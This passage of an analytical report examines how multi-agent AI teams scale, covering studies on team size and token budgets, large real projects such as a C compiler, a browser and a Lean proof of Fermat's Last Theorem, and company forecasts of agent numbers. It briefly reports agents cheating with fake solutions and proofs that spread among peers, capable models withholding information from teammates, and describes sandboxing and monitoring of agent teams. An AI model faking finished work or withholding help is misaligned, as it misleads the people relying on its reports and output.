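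Cheating also makes a growing team look more productive than it is, because the record counts each fake solution as finished work. ScaleMAS could be vulnerable, since its search favours entries that other agents build on. Qi and colleagues tested groups with a faulty agent, but that agent published nothing, which a group can cope with more easily than an agent that cheats convincingly. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

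### One agent or many at equal compute

A team of eight agents may beat a single agent only because it uses eight times the computing power. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same total computing budget, which none of these studies fully does.

Kim and colleagues matched the reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, and allowed the single agent more rounds. Coordinator teams still took more turns, with an average of 27.7 compared with 7.2 for single agents. The two had almost the same average success rate, but the single agent's success per token was 3.1 times higher, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens in total.

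Even the 81% gain on financial analysis might disappear if the budgets were fully equal. A single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time. If it made three independent attempts, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the coordinator team. Nobody ran this comparison, and 72% is an upper limit for the single agent, because someone would have to recognise the right answer and repeated attempts often share mistakes.

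Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela in which single agents outperformed teams on questions requiring several linked facts when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

The ScaleMAS experiments compare groups with other groups at similar token use, and sharing wins clearly:

| Task and model | Tokens per problem | With the shared store | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Qwen3.5-9B | About 20 million | 60.0% (8 agents) | 26.0% (16 agents reading one shared context) |
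| Web research, Claude-5-Sonnet | About 3.5 million | 79.8% (8 agents) | 73.0% (8 debating agents) |

On software repairs, four sharing agents matched the 80% success rate of eight independent ones with about half the tokens.

None of these comparisons tests one agent with the budget of eight. On web research, though, one agent with a private store of notes scored 38.1% and four agents without any store scored 38.0%, so the store helped about as much as three extra agents.

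Teams are easier to justify when time matters. On web research with Qwen3.5-9B, eight agents sharing information took an average of 205 turns each, while an agent working alone took 304. The group used 5.4 times as many turns in total, but it could finish in about two-thirds of the time and was right far more often.

### Why the results conflict

The studies put the point where gains level off anywhere from three agents to more than 128.

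| Study | Largest group | Where gains level off |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | 5 to 7 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 30 | 3 to 5 on easier questions, about 10 on harder ones |
| Qi and colleagues | 128 | 8 on software, 16 on proofs, above 128 on contradictions |
| Wu and colleagues | 32 | Not measured; tokens per agent are lowest near 8 |
| Vaid | 256 | Not measured; the experiments count cheating |

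Task type explains much of the spread in results. When agents search manuals for contradictions, each extra agent can look somewhere new. Extra agents can't do this when they follow a Minecraft recipe or answer a multiple-choice question, where they all choose from the same four options.

But task type can't be the whole explanation, because two studies used the same web research benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, and got different results. The best team in Kim and colleagues' study raised success from 31.8% to 34.7%, while Qi and colleagues' four agents that shared information reached 55.1%. The token budgets were very different, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens allowed per attempt in the first study and about 20 million tokens of all kinds used by a group of eight in the second. On a tight budget, messages between agents use up tokens needed for the work. With millions of tokens, agents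 can search widely and save effort by reusing what others have found.

Independent agents also did badly in Kim and colleagues' study and fairly well in the other. How a team combines its answers can matter as much as how many agents it has. Kim and colleagues joined the outputs together, so a wrong answer stayed in the result even if another agent had the right one.

Stronger base models leave less room for improvement on a given task, and their answers are more alike. When Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with a 32-billion-weight one, c on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, so the ceiling fell from 1.2 effective agents to just over 1. Mixing three families of small models lowered c to 0.54 and raised the ceiling to 1.9. But in Kim and colleagues' trials on web research, coordinator teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average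 than teams using only the stronger model.

Stronger models don't necessarily cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models on a task where agents could help others without any disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

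But a stronger model can take on harder tasks, where there is again room to improve. Claude-5-Sonnet rose from 10.6% to 57.5% on a test with twice as many passages as the one used for Qwen3.5-9B. A finding that teams no longer help on last year's benchmark is therefore weak evidence about harder work. The newest models Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the 45% threshold may differ for today's models.

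### From hundreds of agents to thousands

Extending the fitted formulas to 1,000 agents gives wildly different answers. Kim and colleagues found that total turns grow with team size roughly as:

turns = 2.72 × (N + 0.5)^1.724

For 1,000 agents, the formula predicts about 400,000 turns, or 400 per agent, compared with 7 for an agent working alone. But it comes from averages over teams of at most four, and in ScaleMAS, turns per agent fell as the group grew to eight. The formula probably describes teams that coordinate by sending messages, and there is little reason to apply it to agents that use a shared store.

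Bertalanič and Fortuna's law gives a firmer prediction for agents that all answer the same question. On arithmetic, 1,000 debating agents would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and 1,000 agents that only recheck their own answers would be equivalent to about 16. Uncertainty in the two parameters for the rechecking agents puts that second figure between 12 and 23. Even if the law is somewhat wrong for groups this large, having thousands of copies vote on one question looks like a poor use of chips.

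The experiments on divided work are too small to be conclusive. The contradiction test that Qi and colleagues ran with 128 agents had only 160 passages, little more than one per agent. A fair test of thousands of agents would need a much larger job. Their design removes one known obstacle, because the amount an agent reads in each search doesn't grow with the group. It is still unknown whether search can find the right entries among the output of 10,000 agents.

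Cheating may spread more in such a group than it did in Vaid's networks, because each of his agents saw only six others, while a common store could make a popular cheat visible to everyone. But it may spread less among models like Claude Opus 5.5, which he didn't test in networks.

Going from 128 agents to about 1,000 is an eightfold increase, the same as going from 16 to 128. In ScaleMAS, the increase from 16 to 128 agents raised the score on contradictions from 29% to 51%, but raised the score on proofs by less than four points.

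## What large agent teams have done in practice

The largest experiments on agent teams used 256 agents, but companies have used larger teams on real projects. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had about 2,000 agents building a web browser at once in January 2026. Later that year, Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Simulated societies can include many more agents, but those agents don't share a task, so they aren't teams in this sense.

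| Project | Most agents at once | Time taken | What people did | Checks on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, Anthropic | 16 | 2 weeks | Designed the tests and the program that ran the agents | Test suites and real software |
| Web browser, Cursor | About 2,000 | 1 week | Wrote the instructions | Compiler errors, screenshots and real web pages |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic | Dozens | 11 days | Set priorities now and then | The proof checker Lean and two independent checkers |
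| Classification of finite simple groups, Axiom Math | Dozens | 24 days | Directed the agents and helped repair a gap in the published proof | Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, Anthropic | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | Supplied 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first run | Lean |

### What the teams produced

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the language C. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. Theirs can build a working Linux system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most test suites. But the programs it produces are less efficient than those from the standard compiler, GCC, even when GCC's optimisations are all turned off. It also relies on GCC to compile the code for one early stage of starting Linux,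 because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

Cursor's browser was larger and rougher, with more than a million lines of code. It could show Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, because one agent had switched off JavaScript support while others were still writing it. Cursor never meant people to use the browser, and Jonas Nelle, an engineer there, told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

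The other three projects were formal proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step, including steps a mathematician would skip as obvious. Anthropic reports that its agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. The proof is correct, but most of it isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

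The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the Lean version has 43.1 million lines and departs from the published arguments in 34 notable places. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the agents found a counterexample to a claim in a 1986 proof, and Axiom then worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a new theorem to fill the gap.

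### Dividing a project

The compiler team could divide its work easily at first, because each agent could take a different failing test. An agent claimed a task by saving a text file named after the task in a shared folder. Git, a program that records and combines changes to files, managed the folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and that agent chose another task.

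This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had handled, and the agent could narrow it down by having GCC compile more of them. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files, but only because a person had found a way to split the task.

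Formal proofs also look hard to divide, since theorems build on earlier theorems. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a project led from Tsinghua University that formalized four of the theorems behind the classification. The proof of one of them contained 30,298 mathematical declarations, and the longest chain of dependent declarations had 458 levels. If every declaration took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depended on, no number of agents could finish more than about 66 times as fast as one (30,298 ÷ 458).

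Agents can avoid much of this waiting because Lean lets them use a statement before anyone has proved it, as long as someone eventually does. In the first Fermat run, the agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and other agents could ask the platform which pieces were ready to work on. The platform also kept statements and proofs in separate files, so many agents could work without editing the same file.

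An agent can spend days trying to prove a statement that turns out to be false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The agents also checked each other's time estimates. One agent had estimated that a step would take a few days, and another noticed that it depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months. Estimates could also be too long. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major part of the proof, and the agents finished it that evening.

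Axiom's staff gave its agents more of the plan in advance by supplying an initial blueprint. 虎嗅网 reports that the work consisted of 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

### Coordinating without a queue

The agents in Cursor's first team had equal status and no coordinator. They used a shared file to claim tasks and see what others were doing, and had to lock it before making changes. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it.

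If waiting explains the whole loss, we can set κ to zero in the universal scalability law and solve for σ, the share of work that had to pass through the lock. The 20 agents produced two to three times the output of one, so σ was between 0.30 and 0.47. At those values, even an unlimited number of agents could do only two to three and a half times the work of one. The compiler team also used locks, but each covered a single task, so an agent that found one task taken could start another at once.

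Even without the lock, Cursor's agents avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes with nobody in charge. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several designs with separate roles that the team tried next. In one, a planner wrote the whole plan, an executor handed out the parts, and a judge decided whether the job was finished. This made an agent responsible for the hard problems, but the system could move no faster than its slowest worker. In the next design, a single executor planned, reviewed, merged and supervised at the same time. It paused at random, did work it should have handed out, and declared the job finished too early.

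The final design has a planner that owns the whole job and does no coding. It can create subplanners that own parts of the job, and these can create subplanners of their own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report, including any concerns and unexpected findings, to the planner that set the task. Planners can therefore change course without every agent having to keep track of all the others.

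Cursor had also put one agent, the integrator, in charge of quality and merging. Hundreds of workers were waiting for it, so Lin removed the role and let workers merge their own changes.

Anthropic's 1,000-agent team had one lead and 999 helpers, which could have produced an even longer queue. If the lead had spent one minute on each helper, one round of instructions would have taken 16.7 hours, more than half the run. But the agents also had a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. A database can accept changes from many users at once without corrupting the data, whereas Cursor's agents had failed to update their file this way.

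The first Fermat team failed at first because its agents lost track of the project, and succeeded only after switching to Prove2Me. The later team succeeded with general tools, perhaps because it used a better model. But it also started with 59 intermediate milestones, so it had much of the plan the first team had to work out.

### Merging changes and handling errors

At its peak, the Cursor team made about 1,000 commits an hour. A commit is a set of changes saved to the project's history. With 2,000 agents, that is an average of about one commit per agent every two hours. The agents made 10 million tool calls during the week and the project has nearly 30,000 commits, an average of roughly 330 tool calls per commit.

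Two agents that change the same lines create a merge conflict, which one of them must resolve. Lin told Willison that most of Cursor's commits had no conflicts, because the planners had given the agents separate parts of the browser. In the compiler project, agents chose their own tasks and had frequent conflicts, but they could usually resolve them.

The two teams treated broken code in opposite ways. Late in the compiler project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to stop agents from committing such changes. When Cursor tried requiring every commit to be fully correct, a single typo could hold up the whole team while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a separate cleaned-up version for release.

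Team size probably explains much of the difference. At 1,000 commits an hour, a team that tests commits one after another has 3.6 seconds for each, which is too short to compile a browser. A team of sixteen agents commits less often, so it has far more time for each test. Formal proofs largely avoid the problem, because an agent can check its proof of one statement without rebuilding all the others.

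Tests also have to suit the agents that run them. Carlini found that agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its changes had broken something, but different agents got different samples, which together covered all the tests. He also kept the printed results to a few lines, because long printouts fill an agent's context with useless text.

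Lean is a much stricter test, but it doesn't check whether the agents have proved the right theorem. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib. Anthropic also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and contained no placeholders for unproved steps. Such checks matter for large teams, given how quickly fake proofs spread among the 100 agents in Google DeepMind's run.

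### Machines, lost sessions and access

Ordinary computers limited these teams before AI chips did. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half the runs because memory, disk or processing power ran out. For the 1,000-agent run, it gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

Cursor fitted about 300 agents on each of its large machines, so 2,000 agents needed about seven machines. Each machine had its own planners and its own part of the browser to work on. Cursor's figure of 2,000 agents is accurate for the whole project, but the largest group under one top planner was probably closer to 300.

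After Lin limited the agents' memory use, disks became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling the same large program at once. In a later run, the agents split the browser's code into many smaller packages that they could compile separately. The agents then worked several times as fast, using the same coordination method.

Long runs also have to survive the loss of individual agents. One agent in the compiler project accidentally shut itself down with a command that stopped every program of a certain type. Such a loss does little damage if the work is stored outside the session. Carlini's agents started a new session for each task, nearly 2,000 in total, and used the project's files, progress notes and Git history to see where it stood. Cursor's agents summarised their own histories when they ran short of context, but Lin found that they still needed occasional fresh starts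 to keep them from drifting from the goal.

A thousand agents also take far more actions than people can watch. Anthropic's sandboxes had no internet access, and their only outside connection was a gateway that passed on only requests to the model, Git and the database. A program called a classifier checked whether each command and file edit was allowed before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The agents also had a time limit, and the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time left, one every hour and a half on average.

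### Tokens, speed and cost

The two Fermat runs are the closest thing to a comparison between a medium-sized team and a very large one.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Output of the whole team | 6,300 tokens a second | 19,400 tokens a second |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
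| Output tokens at list prices | $300,000 | $80,000 |

The second team finished about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many tokens and wrote them three times as fast. The saving in tokens may have little to do with team size, since the second team had a newer model, a list of milestones and 47 results from the first run. The extra agents would then account for only a threefold gain, unless having more of them also helped the team find a shorter proof. If "dozens" means about 50, the team grew 20-fold but produced only three times as many tokens per second.

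The costs are rough estimates based on output prices of $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*) and $40 for Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The first run used an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. The estimates exclude input tokens and the virtual machines.

Agent teams can read more tokens than they write. The compiler team read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, for just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. A screenshot in Willison's interview shows one Cursor group after 46 hours, with 9 planners and 111 tasks in progress. The group had read 12.9 billion tokens, written 514 million and finished 232 tasks. Dividing these totals by the number of finished tasks alone gives about 56 million tokens read and 2.2 million written per task.

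Lin puts Cursor's total at "trillions of tokens". If it was two trillion, the million-line browser took 2 million tokens per line, more than 90 times the compiler's figure of about 21,000. The companies may count cached text differently, and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but a gap this large suggests that much of the larger team's work never reached the final product. Lin describes the system as not perfectly efficient.

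The 1,000 Fermat agents averaged about 19 tokens a second each, and the 16 compiler agents about 7. The 120 Cursor agents averaged about 26 if all of them were active throughout. A forecast that allows 35 tokens a second per agent therefore assumes a higher rate than any of these teams averaged. The teams were probably slower because their agents spent much of their time compiling, testing and waiting.

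### How much people still do

Human involvement varied widely across these projects. In the first Fermat run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, though the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally gave instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Once Cursor's browser team had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Axiom's staff directed its agents throughout, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* lists 31 human contributors. Axiom used dozens of agents, so it may have had only a few per person.

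Even in the most independent runs, people did a lot of work beforehand. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Lin had to rewrite the instructions for Cursor's agents several times. When he told agents to implement the official web standards, they spent time on features that few pages use. He also hadn't specified which outside libraries they could use, so they included some for parts of the browser that he had wanted them to write themselves. A mistake in the instructions wastes more work with a large team, because hundreds of agents follow it for days.

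Someone also has to review the agents' work. Cursor used agents for over three weeks to move its own product from one web framework to another. The change added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. The new code passed the automated tests but still needed careful review. A hypothetical reviewer who read 500 lines an hour would need 532 hours, or about 13 working weeks, to read the additions, and the company would benefit little from the agents' speed if it had to wait that long.

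Formal proofs need much less review, which helps explain why so many of the largest successes are in mathematics. A reader who trusts Lean has to check only that the final statement and its definitions mean what they should. That is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, but takes more work for the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement has to define 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups.

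People still supervise much of the everyday work at AI companies. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute. AI wrote most of the production code, so writing it is no longer the main use of people's time. If people spend the same time as before on each of the 88%, leaving the other 12% entirely to agents lets each person handle only about 14% more changes. Companies can gain much more by cutting the time a person spends on each change.

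Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It isn't directly comparable with Google's figure, which covers code changes rather than research and development as a whole. But the share rose steeply in six months, and a forecaster who assumes agents will always need as much supervision as they do today will probably be wrong.

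In Epoch AI's November test, no model met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2, an early version of which proved Fermat's theorem in a team of 1,000 agents. The proof had a fixed goal and a checker that could accept or reject every step. Research for a client or a report often has neither, and adding agents doesn't provide them.

### Missing failures and missing comparisons

Companies choose which runs to publish, and they rarely devote an article to a failure. Most of the publicly known failures are mentioned as background to a success, such as Anthropic's early attempts at Fermat and its crashed 100-agent runs. Nobody outside these companies knows how many other large runs produced nothing useful, so readers can't calculate a success rate from the published successes.

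*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt by the design-tool company Brilliant at the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. After about 20 hours, the project's website showed 117 agents, 5,369 sessions and 457 lemmas (small supporting results) that had passed Lean. Maier points out that these counts don't show progress toward an answer. Lean can confirm that each lemma is true, but not that it is useful. In the Fermat runs, the agents were following a proof that mathematicians already had, so finished lemmas were a much better sign of progress.

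Published runs also seldom include a comparison with a smaller team on the same job. FormaTheoria is a partial exception. Its developers ran independent tasks in parallel, proved shared prerequisites only once, and made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. The result shows parallel work helped, but not how the gain would change with more agents.

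Anthropic researchers used only three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a major result in number theory, in three days. Nine days after the classification, Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that the formal version has about 16 million lines. Large formalizations are evidently repeatable, but their size doesn't show how many agents they needed.

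To learn what 1,000 agents add, Anthropic would have to give teams of 10 and 100 agents the same 60 statements, model and starting results, with a separate machine for each agent. The failed 100-agent runs don't provide this comparison because the shared computer broke down before anyone could see how well the agents worked together.

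## Public forecasts and company roadmaps, and how they turned out

Companies that run agents also make public predictions about them, which reach far more people than any calculation based on chips and memory. Nearly everyone who made the best-known claims sells agents, chips or market research. The table shows where each claim stood in December 2026.

| Claim | Made | Due | What it counts | Outcome so far |
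|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce: 1 billion agents with customers | September 2024 | September or end of 2025 | Unclear | No total in its main figures; almost certainly missed |
| SoftBank: 1 billion agents | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents deployed | Far short, with 2.5 million created |
| IDC: 1.3 billion agents | May 2025 | 2028 | Unclear | Open, but IDC's next forecast was lower |
| IDC: over 1 billion agents | December 2025 | 2029 | Agents active each day | Open |
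| Barclays: chips for 1.5 to 22 billion agents | March 2025 | 2026 | Capacity, probably in users | Far too high for concurrent agents |
| Nvidia: 7.5 million agents, 75,000 employees | March 2026 | About 2036 | Agents running | Open |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Useful work | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI: automated researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Useful work | Open |

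### Salesforce's billion agents

In September 2024, the business software company Salesforce had just introduced Agentforce, a product for building agents that handle tasks such as customer service. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he wanted "a billion agents with our customers in the next 12 months", as Ford and Chang (2024) reported in *Salesforce shares surge on news of CEO Benioff's billion-agent AI strategy*. The shares rose 5.4% that day, their biggest one-day gain in almost four months. Salesforce's website quotes Benioff with a slightly later deadline, "to empower one billion agents with Agentforce by the end of 2025". Neither version makes clear whether an agent counts once a customer has set it up or only while it is working.

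Only Salesforce could have counted these agents. In his opening remarks on the first earnings call after the deadline, in February 2026, Benioff gave the number of human employees (83,000) but described the agents only as "lots of agents running around as well".

The numbers Benioff did give, in Salesforce's *Q4 FY26 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), make a billion agents very unlikely. The company had closed 29,000 Agentforce deals in 15 months, so a billion agents would have meant about 34,000 per deal. Benioff also introduced a measure called the "agentic work unit", which is one completed action, such as updating a record or making a decision. Agents had completed 2.4 billion of these in total, so a billion agents would have averaged two or three each since the product's launch. Salesforce had used 19 trillion tokens to date, about as many as OpenAI's models produced in a single day in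 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

A count of completed actions is closer to useful work than a count of agents, although a trivial update counts as much as an important decision. The new measure has been hard to track over time. Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*, reports that in December 2026 Salesforce left Agentforce's revenue out of its results and pointed investors to 7.2 billion work units for the quarter. Salesforce recalculated the previous quarter's total as 4 billion, so neither number is comparable with the 771 million it reported for the quarter that ended in January. According to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), the total also includes tasks done by AI features other than agents.

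### SoftBank's billion and its 2.5 million

In July 2025, Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, also planned for a billion agents, to be deployed by the end of that year, according to heise online's *Softbank*. He estimated that it would take about 1,000 agents to replace one employee, so a billion would do the work of a million people. Tech Edition's *SoftBank plans a billion AI agents to boost workers like 'thousand-armed deities'* (2025) adds that the agents might be able to copy themselves.

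SoftBank Corp., the group's telecommunications company, was already running a smaller campaign. At a staff meeting in June, managers showed employees how to build an agent in ten minutes and asked each to make 100 by the end of August. SoftBank's *AI Agents Will Create True Value as "Digital Labor"* (2025) reports that 20,000 employees made 900,000 agents in the first six weeks. The total had passed 2.5 million by the end of August (SoftBank, 2025). At 100 agents each, 20,000 employees would have made 2 million, so the campaign appears to have met its goal.

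But that goal was to make employees comfortable with AI, and the company judged it by a survey in which nearly 90% of respondents said they understood generative AI better. SoftBank didn't report how many of the agents anyone used again. An employee who built 125 agents at ten minutes each would have spent about 21 hours on them, and probably few employees had 125 separate tasks worth automating.

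The 2.5 million agents are one four-hundredth of Son's target. Coverager's *SoftBank CEO says society that coexists with AI is near* reports that SoftBank Corp.'s chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, was still citing 2.5 million when he looked ahead to 2026. Other companies in the group may have made more, but there is no sign that SoftBank came close to the target, even counting every agent ever created.

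The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* reports that Son has since made a much larger forecast, of 100 trillion agents by 2040, but offered no model to support it. Dividing his forecast AI cost of $5 trillion a year by 100 trillion agents leaves five cents a year for each. Running Claude Fable 5 as an agent costs roughly $50 an hour at the price Epoch AI's estimate seems to assume, so five cents would pay for less than four seconds. Both of Son's forecasts can be right only if prices fall enormously, if most agents hardly ever run, or both.

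SoftBank benefits when people expect large numbers of agents, because it invests in AI companies and rents out AI computing power. Son may be sincere, but SoftBank's interest is a reason to want evidence for his round-number forecast.

### IDC's two forecasts

At its Build conference in May 2025, Microsoft presented a forecast of 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028. The number comes from a short, Microsoft-sponsored report by the market research firm IDC, as a footnote on Microsoft's slide (2025) shows. The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* (2025) credits the forecast to Microsoft and adds "in operation", which isn't on the slide. Microsoft later used the same number when it launched Agent 365, a product for managing agents, as Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI* reports.

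IDC's next forecast, *Agent Adoption* (2025), published that December, predicts more than 1 billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. Perilli's *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (2026) repeated the forecast in April. A 40-fold increase over four years is about 2.5-fold a year, which would put the total for 2028 at around 400 million, less than a third of IDC's earlier forecast. "Actively deployed" may exclude agents that the first forecast included, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean IDC has become more pessimistic.

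The December forecast also implies that about 25 million agents were active worldwide in 2025. If that is roughly right, Salesforce and SoftBank each aimed to have 40 times the worldwide total by the end of that year.

IDC's agents are also much less busy than the ones in the capacity estimates. For 2029 it forecasts 217 billion actions and 3.7 trillion tokens a day, at a cost of $68 billion a year. Dividing each by a billion agents gives:

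| For each agent | IDC's forecast for 2029 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 217 | |
| Tokens per day | 3,700 | About 119,000 read from the cache at one median step in the TraceLab sessions |
| Cost per year | $68 | About 80 minutes of Fable 5 at $50 an hour |

All of IDC's agents together would use 43 million tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second each, that is enough for about 1.2 million agents writing at once. IDC's billion agents and Epoch AI's 33 to 171 million therefore can't be compared directly. IDC's count is higher, but its agents could need far less hardware.

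The token figure is doubtful. It works out at 17 tokens per action, or about a dozen words, and Google alone was already processing around 32 trillion tokens a day for all purposes in July 2025. IDC labels the unit "TeraTokens/Calls", so perhaps some of the 3.7 trillion are calls to a model or another program, each of which could involve thousands of tokens. That would make 17 calls per action, which is more believable, but the $68 billion would then come to about a two-hundredth of a cent per call, which seems too cheap for most calls to a large model.

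IDC also predicts that by 2027 the world's 2,000 largest companies will use ten times as many agents and a thousand times as many tokens and calls. Each agent would use a hundred times as many tokens and calls on average, so data centre plans based only on the number of agents would greatly underestimate demand.

It will be hard to check any of these forecasts. No public register of active agents exists, and IDC's totals come from its own model, so in 2029 they will probably be compared with estimates from a later version of that model. IDC sells its research to technology companies, many of which want their customers to expect a boom in agents.

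### Barclays' 1.5 to 22 billion

In March 2025, analysts at the bank Barclays, led by Ross Sandler, estimated how many agents the industry's chips could support the next year, without predicting that so many would exist. According to *Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?* (2025), they expected about 16 million AI chips to be online in 2025 and assumed that a fifth of them could run agents. They calculated that those chips could support 1.5 billion agents on expensive models such as OpenAI's o1, or 22 billion on cheap ones such as DeepSeek's R1.

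The number of chips was reasonable. Epoch AI later counted the equivalent of about 15 million H100s at the end of 2025, though Barclays counted chips of all speeds equally. The number of agents per chip is the problem:

1.5 billion ÷ 3.2 million chips = about 470 agents per chip

22 billion ÷ 3.2 million chips = about 6,900 agents per chip

NVIDIA's launch results on AA-AgentPerf were 57.5 concurrent agents for a GB300 and 1.4 for an H200. The H200 is more typical of the chips in use in 2025. Even if every chip had been a GB300, Barclays' range would be at least eight times too high as an estimate of concurrent agents.

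Barclays probably had something closer to users in mind. The analysts wrote that efficient models would let the industry support "15x more users", and 15 is almost exactly the ratio between the two ends of their range. Many users can share a chip if each needs it only briefly. On an H200 serving 1.4 agents at a time, 470 users would get about four minutes of agent time a day each, and 6,900 users would get about 18 seconds. Four minutes is enough for a few questions to a chatbot but not for a long coding session. (The H200 result is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so smaller models would allow more.)

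Three months earlier, the same team had warned that existing chips might not meet the demand for inference in 2026, and that planned spending on chips would have to rise fourfold, to nearly $300 billion (Wallstreetcn, 2024). DeepSeek released R1 between the two notes, and its low cost probably explains much of why the team became more confident.

The earlier warning has held up better. Chip rental prices and Anthropic's cuts to customers' quotas both pointed to a shortage in 2026. The March analysts expected most agents to run on cheap models, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in 2026, so a lot of demand went to expensive ones. The shortage shows that the 22 billion figure was a poor guide to whether there would be enough chips, though it doesn't refute the figure as a claim about what chips could support if everyone chose a cheap model.

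Barclays sells advice to investors in companies that sell agents, though it doesn't sell agents itself. Its estimate is the easiest in this group to break down into its inputs, because the analysts gave the number of chips and the share they assumed. The only other figure needed is how many hours a day an agent runs, which they left out.

### Nvidia's agents per employee

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has twice described how many AI agents the company might have. In a podcast in October 2024, he hoped that Nvidia would "someday" have 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants, or 2,000 per employee, according to IBTimes UK's *US Tech Company, Not Google Or Salesforce, Wants To Employ 50,000 Employees*. In March 2026, he hoped that in ten years it would have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents, or 100 per employee, according to Angelo (2026), *Jensen Huang just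 painted the most bold image of AI's future*.

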